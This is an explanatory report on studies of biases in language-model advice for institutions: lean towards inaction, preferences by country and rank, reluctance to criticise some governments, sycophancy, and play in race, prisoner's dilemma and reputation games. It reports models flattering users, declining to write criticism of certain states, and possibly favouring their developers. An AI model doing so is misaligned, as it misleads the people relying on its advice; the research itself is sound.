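The fourth study looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). One had only its initial training on text, one had been trained further by Meta as a chatbot, and one had been trained by other researchers on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version leaned strongly towards inaction and "no". This is more direct evidence of a cause than Cheng and colleagues have for sycophancy, because all three versions share the same starting point, but it covers only one family of models.

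Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) give newer figures in *OMIT the Action*. They wrote 218 pairs of scenarios in which doing nothing leads to one outcome in the first version and the opposite outcome in the second. In one pair, a friend will put down an injured deer only if asked to in one version, and will do so unless stopped in the other. A model counts as biased if it recommends doing nothing in both versions. The bias rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. Larger models were less biased than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 11% with 70 billion.

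These rates would probably be lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers selected scenarios on which different moral theories disagree. The average across the eight models was about 30% on the selected scenarios and 17% on a random sample of all valid scenarios. The design also doesn't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for "no", since doing nothing is the "no" answer in both versions. Gemini's rate was low, but it recommended acting in both versions 23% of the time, which is just as inconsistent.

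In a compliance department, a lean towards inaction would show up as a reluctance to escalate. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* describes a test of eight models on one dilemma, a colleague in a responsible job who may be impaired, set in different workplaces such as hospitals, airlines and law firms. In its standard mode, Mistral's model never recommended formal escalation, even where patients or passengers might be at risk. When set to reason before answering, it recommended immediate escalation in a high-stakes aviation case. Gemini's advice also changed with its settings in some contexts. The article gives no rates, so it is better evidence that models differ than of how much they differ.

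### Country, income and prestige

A model may also favour some applicants over others. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. In a pilot with one request at a time, the models approved every request. The researchers then made the models choose between two people who differed only in country. They tested all 2,560 pairings of 32 Global North countries with 80 Global South countries, presenting each pair in both orders.

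The three large commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) favoured the requester from the Global South, while two small open models, from Google and Meta, favoured the North. The large models' preference mostly followed income. They strongly favoured people from poor countries, but showed little or no preference for the South when the two countries were equally rich. The small models favoured the North regardless of income.

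In a separate test of academic rank, most models put doctoral candidates first, although Claude preferred tenured professors when asked for a CV. The order of the options also affected the small models' choices. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest safety training as a reason for the large models' preference, and geographically skewed training text as a reason for the small models' preference. But the two groups differ in size, training and data, so the study cannot show which of these differences matters.

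The pilot result matters for institutions because a regulator might see no lean by country when it asks a model to assess applications one by one, but find one when it asks the same model which of two applicants its only free inspector should visit first. Prestige could have a similar effect when the choice is between a well-known bank and a new firm. AlDahoul and colleagues cite several recent studies in which models acting as peer reviewers favoured prominent authors and elite institutions, so the risk is realistic, though none of these studies tested licensing or supervision.

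### State restrictions on criticism

Models are also less willing to criticise some governments than others. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Writing in English as a user in Australia, the board gave 10 commercial models seven requests for text such as critical pamphlets and limericks. The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Claude, for example, wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king.

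The board could not establish the cause. Censorship may have removed criticism from the models' training text, or developers may have made the models cautious about legal risk. A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 supports the first explanation, at least for languages other than English. According to the Associated Press, the study found that government-influenced text in a language can shape the answers that American models give in that language. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition. The study found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

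These results are only indirect evidence about due diligence, because a bank checking a state-owned supplier rarely needs a pamphlet or a limerick. Refusals are also easy to notice. A more serious problem would be a report that leaves out allegations against a minister in one country but includes similar ones in another, because the officer would have no reason to look for what is missing. The Oversight Board's requests did not test for such omissions.

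### The developer's own interests

There is little evidence on whether models favour the companies that make them. The question matters because most of the authorities in the Cambridge survey rely on outside companies' models. Some of these companies also sell cloud storage and office software, and all have an interest in how governments regulate AI. A ministry could therefore ask a model to compare two bids, one from the model's developer, or to assess a rule that would raise the developer's costs.

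To test directly whether models favour their own developers, researchers could give models from several developers the same pair of bids and swap the company names. If each model preferred whichever bid carried its developer's name, the result would be hard to explain except as favouritism. Comparing real products would be less convincing, because a model may have read more about its developer's products, or those products may be better. INSEAD Knowledge lists commercial priorities among the differences between model developers, but the study it describes did not test whether these affect the models' advice.

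The evidence about one commercial interest, keeping users coming back, is indirect. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were 13% more likely to want to use the approving model again, which gives developers a reason to leave sycophancy in place. But when Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, they found no increase in sycophancy over time, so developers do not seem to be increasingly exploiting this preference. Neither result shows how a model would judge its developer's bid.

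### When a lean is a defensible judgement

Some of these leans may be reasonable. Changing a policy costs money and disrupts people who have planned around it, and a rule that has lasted for years may have merits that a short prompt leaves out. Wynes suggests in the University of Waterloo's release that a preference for the status quo may be good when it protects proven medical advice. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that some human biases are useful shortcuts, and that one way to decide whether a model should keep a bias is to see how well it works in practice.

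The preference for inaction also has a philosophical defence, since many people hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. On that view, a model that would neither order the deer's death nor prevent it is applying a principle. This doesn't explain all of the evidence, because according to Dolan the models in Cheung and colleagues' study preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule. The lean towards "no" has no such defence. A model that answers "no" to both "Should we suspend the licence?" and "Should we leave the licence in force?" has given the regulator two incompatible recommendations, and no set of values supports both.

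Whether to report an impaired colleague may be a difficult personal decision, but a rule can also settle it: an employee with a legal duty to report must do so. In the INSEAD study, adding an explicit duty of this kind barely changed the models' advice, which depended mostly on the risk of physical harm. An institution could accept a model that weighs harm heavily in doubtful cases, but it is a mistake for a compliance adviser to give little weight to a binding duty.

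The preference for requesters from poor countries is harder to classify. A development agency might want it, while an export credit agency with a duty to treat applicants equally would not. The model can reliably apply the right policy only if someone specifies it, and an agency that has never discussed the question may end up with a policy that nobody there chose. The preference would be defensible if the principal decided that need should count and wrote that into the instructions.

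### Are human advisers any better?

People have most of these leans too. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), an experiment published by Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, a large national sample rated a town layout that favours walking and cycling. Those who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than those who read that it already existed. AlDahoul and colleagues based their simulation on a real experiment with emailed requests for a paywalled article, in which signs of the requester's race affected who received it. An institution that rejects a model because it is biased may go back to relying on staff who have the same bias.

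Few studies ask people and models the same questions, which a fair comparison requires. In those that do, the models usually do worse. They endorsed users' actions far more often than people did in Cheng and colleagues' data, and they leaned further towards inaction in Cheung and colleagues' studies. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* finds that GPT-4o also relied more heavily than people on faces when judging competence. The Irish ratings and the chatbots' recommendations use different scales, so they cannot show which lean towards the status quo is stronger.

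Even the matched comparisons are limited because they mostly involve forum users and members of the public. An experienced compliance officer may be less inclined to tell people what they want to hear, or more inclined if the person asking is their manager. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones could lean less.

The number of offices that share an adviser also matters. Suppose 100 offices each have their own human adviser, and the advisers' leans are independent, typically 10 percentage points in size, and equally likely to favour approval or refusal. The average lean across all the offices will then usually be about 1 point (10 divided by the square root of 100). If all the offices switch to one model that leans 5 points towards refusal, each office is typically less biased than before, but the average lean is now 5 points, and a firm that applies to several offices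 meets the same lean every time.

The calculation favours human officers because it treats their leans as independent, which they are not. If most officers prefer existing policies, averaging over 100 of them leaves that preference intact. The model's lean should therefore be compared with the part of the human lean that officers share, which none of these studies measures among professional advisers. A shared model does have the advantage that an institution that discovers the model's lean can correct the instructions once for every office, whereas it would have to retrain the 100 officers one by one.

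## How models estimate payoffs and risks

An adviser with no bias towards any option can still recommend the wrong one if it misjudges payoffs or probabilities. It has to list the options, identify the possible outcomes of each, and estimate every outcome's gain or loss and how likely it is. Multiplying each gain or loss by its probability and adding the results gives an option's expected payoff. A model may show these steps, or it may only name an option, and then the reader cannot see the numbers behind the recommendation.

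Suppose the bank in the payroll example can pay €40,000 for an independent test of the supplier's controls, and a leak of payroll data would cost it €900,000. If the adviser estimates that the test would cut the chance of a leak from 6% to 1%, the test is worth €45,000 and the bank should buy it. If the adviser puts the starting chance at 5% instead, the test is worth only €36,000 and the bank should not buy it. The tester's quote gives the price, and the bank's insurer may have a figure for the cost of a leak. But probably no document gives the chance of a leak, so the adviser has to guess it.

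An error of one percentage point matters here because the bank is close to the threshold where its best option changes. If a leak cost €5 million, the test would be worth buying at either estimate, so the same error wouldn't change the decision. Expected payoffs also don't reflect how well the bank could absorb a loss. A bank that couldn't survive a €900,000 loss might sensibly buy the test even if doing so had a lower expected payoff.

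### The AI race game

In real cases nobody knows the true chance of a leak, so it is hard to say how far off an estimate was. In a game, researchers set the payoffs and risks themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people act as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round both companies choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. Each company also earns a payoff for the round:

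| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Company plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that has gone further wins a prize of 100, and tied companies get 50 each. But a company that wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything, including its earnings from the rounds. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk, *p*, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe. A company that finishes behind keeps its round earnings and faces no setback.

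Unsafe earns more in every round, whatever the rival does, so an adviser that compared only the round payoffs would always recommend it. The prize and the setback can change the answer. The simplest case is one in which each company makes the same choice in every round:

| | Always Safe earns | Always Unsafe earns | Unsafe is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival always Safe** | 9 × 1 + 50 = 59 | (9 × 2.4 + 100)(1 − *p*) = 121.6(1 − *p*) | *p* is below 0.51 |
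| **Rival always Unsafe** | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 | (9 × 2 + 50)(1 − *p*) = 68(1 − *p*) | *p* is below 0.92 |

A company that plays Safe against a Safe rival is guaranteed a payoff of 59, so a moderate risk of losing everything is enough to make Unsafe the worse choice. If the rival plays Unsafe, a company that plays Safe loses the race and earns almost nothing, so it has little to lose by playing Unsafe too.

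### How an error reverses the advice

At a maximum risk of 60%, the best choice depends on what the rival chooses. Safe earns 59 against a Safe rival and 5.4 against an Unsafe one, while Unsafe earns 48.6 and 27.2. If *q* is the probability that the rival is Safe, the expected payoff is 59*q* + 5.4(1 − *q*) for Safe and 48.6*q* + 27.2(1 − *q*) for Unsafe. Safe is better only when *q* is above 0.68.

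Suppose the true value of *q* is 75%. Safe is then worth 45.6 and Unsafe 43.3, so the company should play Safe. An adviser that put the maximum risk at 50% instead of 60% would value Unsafe at 54.1 and recommend it. An adviser that got the risk right but put *q* at 60% would value Safe at 37.6 and Unsafe at 40.1, and would also recommend Unsafe. The company would see the same wrong advice from both, although the first misjudged the technology and the second the competitor.

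The importance of each error depends on the level of risk:

| Maximum setback risk | Safe is better if the rival is Safe with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 50% | never |
| 55% | 85% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 90% | 3% |

When the risk is between 50% and 60%, misestimating it by a few percentage points changes the threshold substantially. At a risk of 90%, however, the adviser can be badly wrong about the rival and still give the right advice.

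An adviser that compared only always playing Safe with always playing Unsafe could also calculate every payoff correctly and still miss the best plan. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a company could play Unsafe once and Safe from then on. It would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize while running only a small risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this earns about 99, compared with 59 for always playing Safe. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, the company could play Safe once and then copy the rival. It would stay half a step behind, so it would never face the setback, and would earn 16.6. At a maximum risk of 90%, always playing Safe earns 5.4 against this rival and always playing Unsafe earns 6.8.

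### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paid them according to their results, and 340 people finished the experiment. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. One figure caption in the paper puts Unsafe play lowest in the 10% group, but the averages and the signs of the statistical tests both indicate that it was highest there. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support this.

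At the highest risk level, a winner who chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds had about a 50% chance of losing everything. Choosing Unsafe occasionally can raise the expected payoff, but choosing it this often is hard to justify on that basis, so an adviser that calculated the odds correctly might well have helped.

Participants seemed to respond more to their rival than to the stated risk. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had done so in the previous round, after controlling for the participant's own last move and position in the race. Participants' willingness to gamble in an earlier task did not predict their choices. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both companies had played Safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to play Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version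 of the analysis and not significant in another. These analyses were also exploratory, chosen after the researchers saw that their main predictions had failed.

### Why a model's moves are indirect evidence about its advice

Most tests of models in games like this one have the model play, whereas an adviser gives its view to someone else, who then chooses. The game's instructions state the payoffs and the maximum risk, but an adviser to a bank would have to find or guess them, which is usually the harder part. A single move is also weak evidence of the model's estimates, since a model may play Unsafe because it underestimates the risk, expects an Unsafe rival, or tends to pick that word. An adviser can show its working, which gives the reader a chance to catch a mistake.

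A model playing a game also pursues its own payoff, while an adviser should pursue the principal's. A model might be more or less careful with someone else's money than with its own points. None of the studies below tested this, or passed a model's advice to a person who then had to choose. Still, if a model plays the same way whether the stated risk is 10% or 90%, an institution has reason to check whether the model's advice would also ignore the risk.

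### How models played the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) reports how seven models played the same game, each against a copy of itself. It appeared a month after the paper on the human experiment and shares two authors with it. For five of the models, it gives the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk, based on ten races per level. The human figures come from the earlier experiment.

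| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Google's Gemini models became more cautious as the risk rose, while OpenAI's two nano models hardly responded to it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the seven, played Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also nearly always played Safe at 60% risk. This pattern matches the calculated best choice against a Safe rival, which changes from Unsafe to Safe at 51% risk. A good estimate would produce the same pattern, but the pattern does not prove that the model did the calculation.

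GPT-5-nano's caution is harder to judge. At a maximum risk of 10%, two companies that always play Safe earn 59 each and two that always play Unsafe earn 61.2 each, so a cautious model playing against a copy of itself earns only slightly less. Against an Unsafe rival, it would earn 5.4 by playing Safe and 61.2 by playing Unsafe. A company that followed this model's play would do well or badly depending on a competitor that was not part of the test.

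At every risk level, some people almost never chose Unsafe and others almost always did, while each model's players mostly stayed close to that model's usual rate. When Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, people produced all eleven and Opus 5 only two. GPT-5.4-nano's average rate of choosing Unsafe, 54%, was close to the human average of 56%, but its choices depended little on its rival's previous move, which was the best predictor of people's choices. Consistent play is fine if the choice is right, but a company that used such a model to predict how competitors would behave might prepare for only one kind of competitor.

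### Supplying the arithmetic

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game, but only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters. It gave 685 answers to questions about the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. However, it correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Leading models can do far harder mathematics, so these failures are little or no evidence of how they would perform. The failures do matter to an institution that runs a small model on its own computers to keep its files private.

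When a prompt included a verified calculator result, the small model's accuracy rose from 52% to 76%. In a separate test, the researchers gave it a card during the race that listed the immediate payoff, progress and effect on its setback risk for every combination of moves. Its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, and its average payoff fell from 42.8 to 42.2. With only 30 races in each condition, neither change is certain, but the result is a reason not to assume that correct figures produce better decisions. The card covered one round at a time, and Unsafe always pays more in a single round, so a model that treated the card as the whole calculation would have wrongly shifted towards Unsafe.

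An institution can avoid some of this by having ordinary software calculate expected payoffs over the whole decision. The model would then supply only the inputs, such as the chance of a setback, and a reader could change an input to see whether the recommendation changes.

### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not change the best choice. If the payoffs in the race were 1,000 times larger, Safe would earn 59,000 against a Safe rival and Unsafe would earn 48,640 at a maximum risk of 60%, so Safe would still be better. Game theorists call this scale invariance. It holds when the numbers measure everything the player cares about. It can fail with real stakes, because a company may survive a loss of €60,000 but not one of €60 million. Changing the units, such as from euros to cents, leaves the stakes the same and should have no effect.

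Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, two suspects under interrogation each get a penalty of 2 if they cooperate with each other and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. At each scale, five models played ten-round games against copies of themselves, in five languages and with four combinations of personality instructions. The researchers repeated each condition ten times, for a total of 10,000 games.

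All five models changed their behaviour with the scale. The gap between a model's most and least cooperative scale was 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 for Qwen3, 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 64 for Grok 4.20. Grok cooperated 27% of the time when the penalties were smallest and 91% of the time when they were twice the original size. Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative as the scale increased. Because the models moved in different directions, their average cooperation rate changed by only 15 points, so reporting only the average would have hidden most of the problem.

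The largest changes came at the small scales, where many penalties were decimals such as 0.06. This could matter in ordinary documents, because a loss written as 60,000 euros in one risk report may appear as 0.06 in another that uses millions of euros. Han and colleagues suggest that models may handle small decimals differently because such payoffs are rare in training text. They also suggest that the story and the personality instructions may have more influence when the penalties look small. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. For four of the five models, the effect was larger in the first round than in later ones. This suggests that it comes more from the printed numbers than from how the game unfolds, although the first-round figures are noisier.

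The five models were either small or ran without the step-by-step reasoning that stronger models do before answering. A model that first works out which option is better should be less sensitive to units, but this study did not test one.

### Language and persona

The language of the prompt also changed the results. At the original scale, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86% of the time in English, 55% in French and 50% in Vietnamese. Changing the scale moved Grok's cooperation between 14% and 100% in English, but only between 46% and 100% in French. The Chinese and Arabic prompts described the numbers as penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward, so comparisons with those two languages mix the effect of language with the effect of a confusing instruction. This flaw cannot explain the differences between English, French and Vietnamese. A regulator with offices in several countries could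 get different advice on the same case if each office writes prompts in its own language, though nobody has tested this with real cases.

A persona is an instruction that tells a model what character to adopt. Pham and colleagues used six personas for the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks, and kept the payoffs and true risks the same. Seven models played with all six, including two from outside the main comparison. Their rates of Unsafe play were between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points higher with the boldest persona than with the most cautious one. For Opus 5, the difference was 81.6 points.

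A principal is entitled to ask for cautious advice, so following a persona is not in itself an error. The danger is that a standing instruction such as "you are a prudent risk officer" could determine the recommendation while the report presents it as the result of a risk assessment. A reader could not tell that this had happened unless the adviser also gave its estimates of the risk and the payoffs.

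Personas can also have the opposite of their intended effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, Han and colleagues told some players "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative, and GPT-5.4 Nano showed no clear effect. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish at every scale. Across all scales, Qwen3 cooperated 7% of the time as a cooperative player and 80% of the time as a selfish one. The most likely explanation is that the game's story makes "cooperative" ambiguous. A cooperative suspect could be one who helps the other suspect or one who helps the police, and these two models may have read it the second way. The word could be just as ambiguous in a compliance adviser's instructions,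 where it might be taken to mean helpful to the supplier or helpful to the regulator.

### Weak response to incentives

Scaling all the payoffs in a game by the same proportion should not affect a player's choice, but changing them relative to one another often should. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, barely reacted to relative changes. They used three kinds of game, including a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each game had six versions with different payoffs, and the model played every version 50 times. The comparison group was 112 people from an earlier experiment.

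In this prisoner's dilemma, 18% of people opened by cooperating when mutual cooperation earned each player 45 points, and 43% did so in the version where it earned each player 75 points and defecting was less tempting. GPT-4o opened by cooperating 94% to 100% of the time in every version.

GPT-4o's choices also conflicted with its own predictions. In one version of the game, two cooperators got 45 points each, two defectors got 15 each, and if only one player defected, the defector got 90 and the cooperator 10. On average, the model predicted that the other player would cooperate 63% of the time after a cooperative opening and 32% of the time after a defection. By those predictions, opening with cooperation is worth about 32 points and opening with defection 39, yet the model cooperated in 94% of its games. That might be reasonable for a player who cares about the other side's payoff. But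 an adviser that chose this way would be giving bad advice to a company that had asked how to maximise its own return, even though its forecasts favoured defection.

By contrast, two newer models trained for reasoning, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never opened with cooperation or returned it. They usually chose whatever would earn them the most points given their predictions, which were pessimistic. In the version where people were most cooperative, half of them returned a cooperative opening, so opening that way would have earned 47.5 points on average, compared with 32 for defecting. In the versions with the same reward for mutual cooperation, o3-mini predicted that only 6% or 7% of players would return a cooperative opening, and it defected at least 97% of the time. Defecting made sense given that prediction, but would have earned fewer points against these people. The prompt did not say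 who the other player was, so o3-mini may not have been predicting how a person would play.

Lu and colleagues also varied the cash value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000, which made no real difference to GPT-4o's play. This is what theory recommends, but perhaps for the wrong reason, since its play also didn't change in response to payoff changes that should have mattered.

### Retraining the preferences

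An institution might try to solve the problem by telling the model what goal to pursue. When Lu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, the share of games it opened with cooperation fell to 66%. But it still always or nearly always returned the other player's cooperation, although defecting at that point always gives a higher payoff.

The researchers then retrained the model on 400 worked examples. Each contained the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, how often the other player was likely to cooperate, and a step-by-step calculation of the best move. One version learned to maximise its own payoff. Another learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would get if both players followed the same strategy, an idea the researchers take from Kant's ethics.

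Retraining changed behaviour more than the instruction had. The self-interested version never returned cooperation. The Kantian version's behaviour varied with the payoffs. It returned cooperation only 32% of the time in the game where mutual cooperation yielded 45, and every time in the others. This fits its training, because in that game a player equally likely to move first or second does better on average if both players follow the rule "cooperate first, defect second". That rule yields 10 in one role and 90 in the other, an average of 50.

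The new preferences also carried over to a simulated market where two sellers repeatedly set prices. Under instructions that encouraged high prices, the original GPT-4o charged close to what a monopolist would, the self-interested version charged less, and the Kantian version charged least. An institution that retrains an adviser this way is therefore making a policy decision, as well as a technical one, about whose gains and losses count.

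The retrained models still made mistakes. The self-interested version opened with cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, even when, by its own predictions, this would earn about 27 points and defecting would earn about 50. Lu and colleagues think the training set contained too many examples in which opening with cooperation was the best move, so the model may have learned to repeat the usual answer instead of calculating the best one.

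## How models judge reciprocity and reputation

People in the AI race experiment responded mostly to what their rival had just done, which is direct reciprocity. Institutions often have no past dealings with the party they are asking about. A bank that has never dealt with a supplier can only look at how the supplier treated others, and what the bank can infer about the supplier from that conduct may depend on who those others were.

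### The donation game

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. One party, the donor, can incur a cost *c* to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit *b*. Giving counts as cooperation and refusing as defection. In the earlier example of two firms that warn each other about security incidents, *b* is 5 and *c* is 2. A firm that warns a stranger gains only if third parties later treat the firm better because of it.

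Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, work out when this happens. Suppose that firms alternate between the two roles, never meet the same partner twice, and help only those that have never refused anyone. A firm that helps gives up *c* now and receives *b* in the next round. If a gain in the next round is worth a fraction γ of the same gain today, helping is worthwhile when γ*b* is at least *c*. For the warnings, γ must be at least 0.4. If only the donor and the recipient can see what the donor did, refusing is always better, because no third party can react to the refusal.

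This arrangement depends on how the firms treat a firm that refuses to help a known refuser. If they count that as an ordinary refusal, a firm that punishes a selfish one damages its own reputation too.

### Four reputation rules

The best-known reputation rules use two facts, which are what the donor did and whether the recipient's standing was good or bad. That makes four cases, so a rule can take the form of four probabilities that the donor receives a good verdict:

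| | Helps a good party | Refuses a good party | Helps a bad party | Refuses a bad party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image Score** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Simple Standing** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shunning** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Stern-Judging** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of how language models apply these rules. The paper misprints the formula for Stern-Judging as (1, 0, 0, 0), which is the formula for Shunning. Its description in words gives (1, 0, 0, 1), as does a table in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020).

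Suppose firm A finds a dangerous fault in a type of valve. Firm B uses the same valve and asks for the details, but B has a bad record because it kept quiet about two faults it found itself. A refuses to share. Under Image Score, A gets a bad verdict because only its own action counts. A also gets a bad verdict under Shunning, but it would have got one for sharing too. Under Simple Standing and Stern-Judging, A keeps its good standing. If A had shared the details, it would still have a good standing under Simple Standing, but not under Stern-Judging, where helping a firm that doesn't help others counts as bad.

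### How 21 models judged the four cases

Pires and colleagues gave 21 models, released between 2023 and early 2025, short stories about two named people, a donor and a recipient. Each story includes an earlier opinion of the recipient assigned to the model, a request for help and whether the donor helped. The model then has to label the donor "good" or "bad". The four combinations of earlier opinion and donor's choice, each presented with five phrasings, nine contexts and 240 ordered pairs of names, produced 43,200 prompts for each model.

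The models largely agreed about conduct towards people in good standing. Nineteen of the 21 always approved when a donor helped such a person, and the other two approved at least 85% of the time. When a donor refused to help such a person, all but one of the models approved at most 25% of the time. The exception was Llama 2 7B, a small, early Meta model, which called almost everyone good.

They disagreed about conduct towards people in bad standing, as these examples show:

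| | Good verdicts for helping a bad party | Good verdicts for refusing a bad party | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi-3.5 Mini** | 100% | 3% | Image Score |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 96% | 14% | Image Score |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 100% | 62% | Between Image Score and Simple Standing |
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 69% | Simple Standing |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 46% | 1% | Between Image Score and Shunning |
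| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 27% | 83% | Stern-Judging |
| **Grok 2** | 72% | 51% | None |

If the models treated firms as they treated people, Llama 3.3 70B would favour firm A in about five out of six versions of the valve case, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in about one out of seven. In most model families, though not Gemma or Llama, judgements shifted from Image Score towards Simple Standing in newer or larger models. An institution that replaces its adviser with a newer model from the same developer could therefore change its reputation rule without knowing it.

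Some of these percentages are based on incomplete data because they leave out responses in which the model declined to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi-4 often declined, particularly when the donor had refused to help. A model that declines may be more useful to an institution than one that picks a word because the prompt demands it.

### Names and context

The researchers ran every model at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes it choose its most likely answer each time. Grok 2's verdict on the same conduct therefore depended mostly on the wording, the names or the type of help, and random sampling does not explain its 51%.

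On average across the models, changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted the share of good verdicts by almost 10% at most. A woman who refused a man was more likely to receive a good verdict than a man who refused a woman. Regional differences were larger when the two names came from different regions.

Context mattered more, with the models almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing to help a bad party when the story specified the help and its costs and benefits than when the story was vague. Some of this difference is reasonable, since refusing money for food is worse than refusing an unspecified favour. Changing the verdict because the donor is called Omar instead of Kevin is harder to defend.

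### What each rule does to cooperation

Pires and colleagues built a mathematical model to see what effect such verdicts would have over time. In the model, 100 parties play the donation game repeatedly. Each party always helps, never helps, or helps only those in good standing. Parties tend to copy strategies that earn more, and occasionally switch at random. Everyone judges donors by the same rule. A party that means to help fails 1% of the time, and observers record the wrong verdict 1% of the time.

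When recipients gain five times what donors give up and everyone has the same opinion of each party, donors help in about 96% of encounters under Stern-Judging, 75% under Simple Standing, 51% under Image Score and 24% under Shunning.

Rules that excuse a refusal towards a bad party do better because they keep more parties in good standing. Suppose that all 100 parties help only those in good standing, and let *r* be the share in good standing. A donor meets a good party with probability *r*, helps it, and receives a good verdict about 98% of the time after errors. With probability 1 − *r*, it meets a bad party and refuses. Under Image Score and Shunning, that refusal earns a good verdict only 1% of the time, by mistake, so *r* settles where *r* = 0.98*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*), which is about one-third. Under Simple Standing and Stern-Judging, it earns a good verdict 99% of the time, so *r* = 0.98*r*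 + 0.99(1 − *r*), or about 98%. One accidental failure to help can start a chain of refusals and bad verdicts under Image Score or Shunning, which the other two rules prevent by excusing refusals towards the party that failed to help.

Stern-Judging outperforms Simple Standing because it counts helping a bad party as bad. Under Simple Standing, a party that helps everyone keeps its good standing, and free riders can exploit its help. That party loses its good standing under Stern-Judging, which makes indiscriminate help a poor strategy to copy.

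How a model judges the treatment of good parties also matters, even though the models seem to agree on this. GPT-4o judges the treatment of bad parties much as Simple Standing does, but it approved of refusing a good party 20% of the time. This leniency lets free riders keep some of their standing, and cooperation under GPT-4o's verdicts was low.

### Why the ranking changes when reputations are private

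Observers who keep their own records can disagree about the same party. Firm A may refuse to cooperate with firm B because A has recorded B as unreliable, while an observer has recorded B as good. Under Stern-Judging, the observer then judges A to be bad for refusing a good firm. Other observers then disagree about A as well, and each disagreement leads to more.

If everyone helps only those in good standing, the equations for Stern-Judging predict that half the observers will eventually consider each party good, and that half will also consider a party good if it never helps anyone. A good reputation then no longer depends on conduct, so nobody gains by helping. Image Score avoids this because it ignores the recipient's standing, and *r* stays at one-third whether or not observers share their records.

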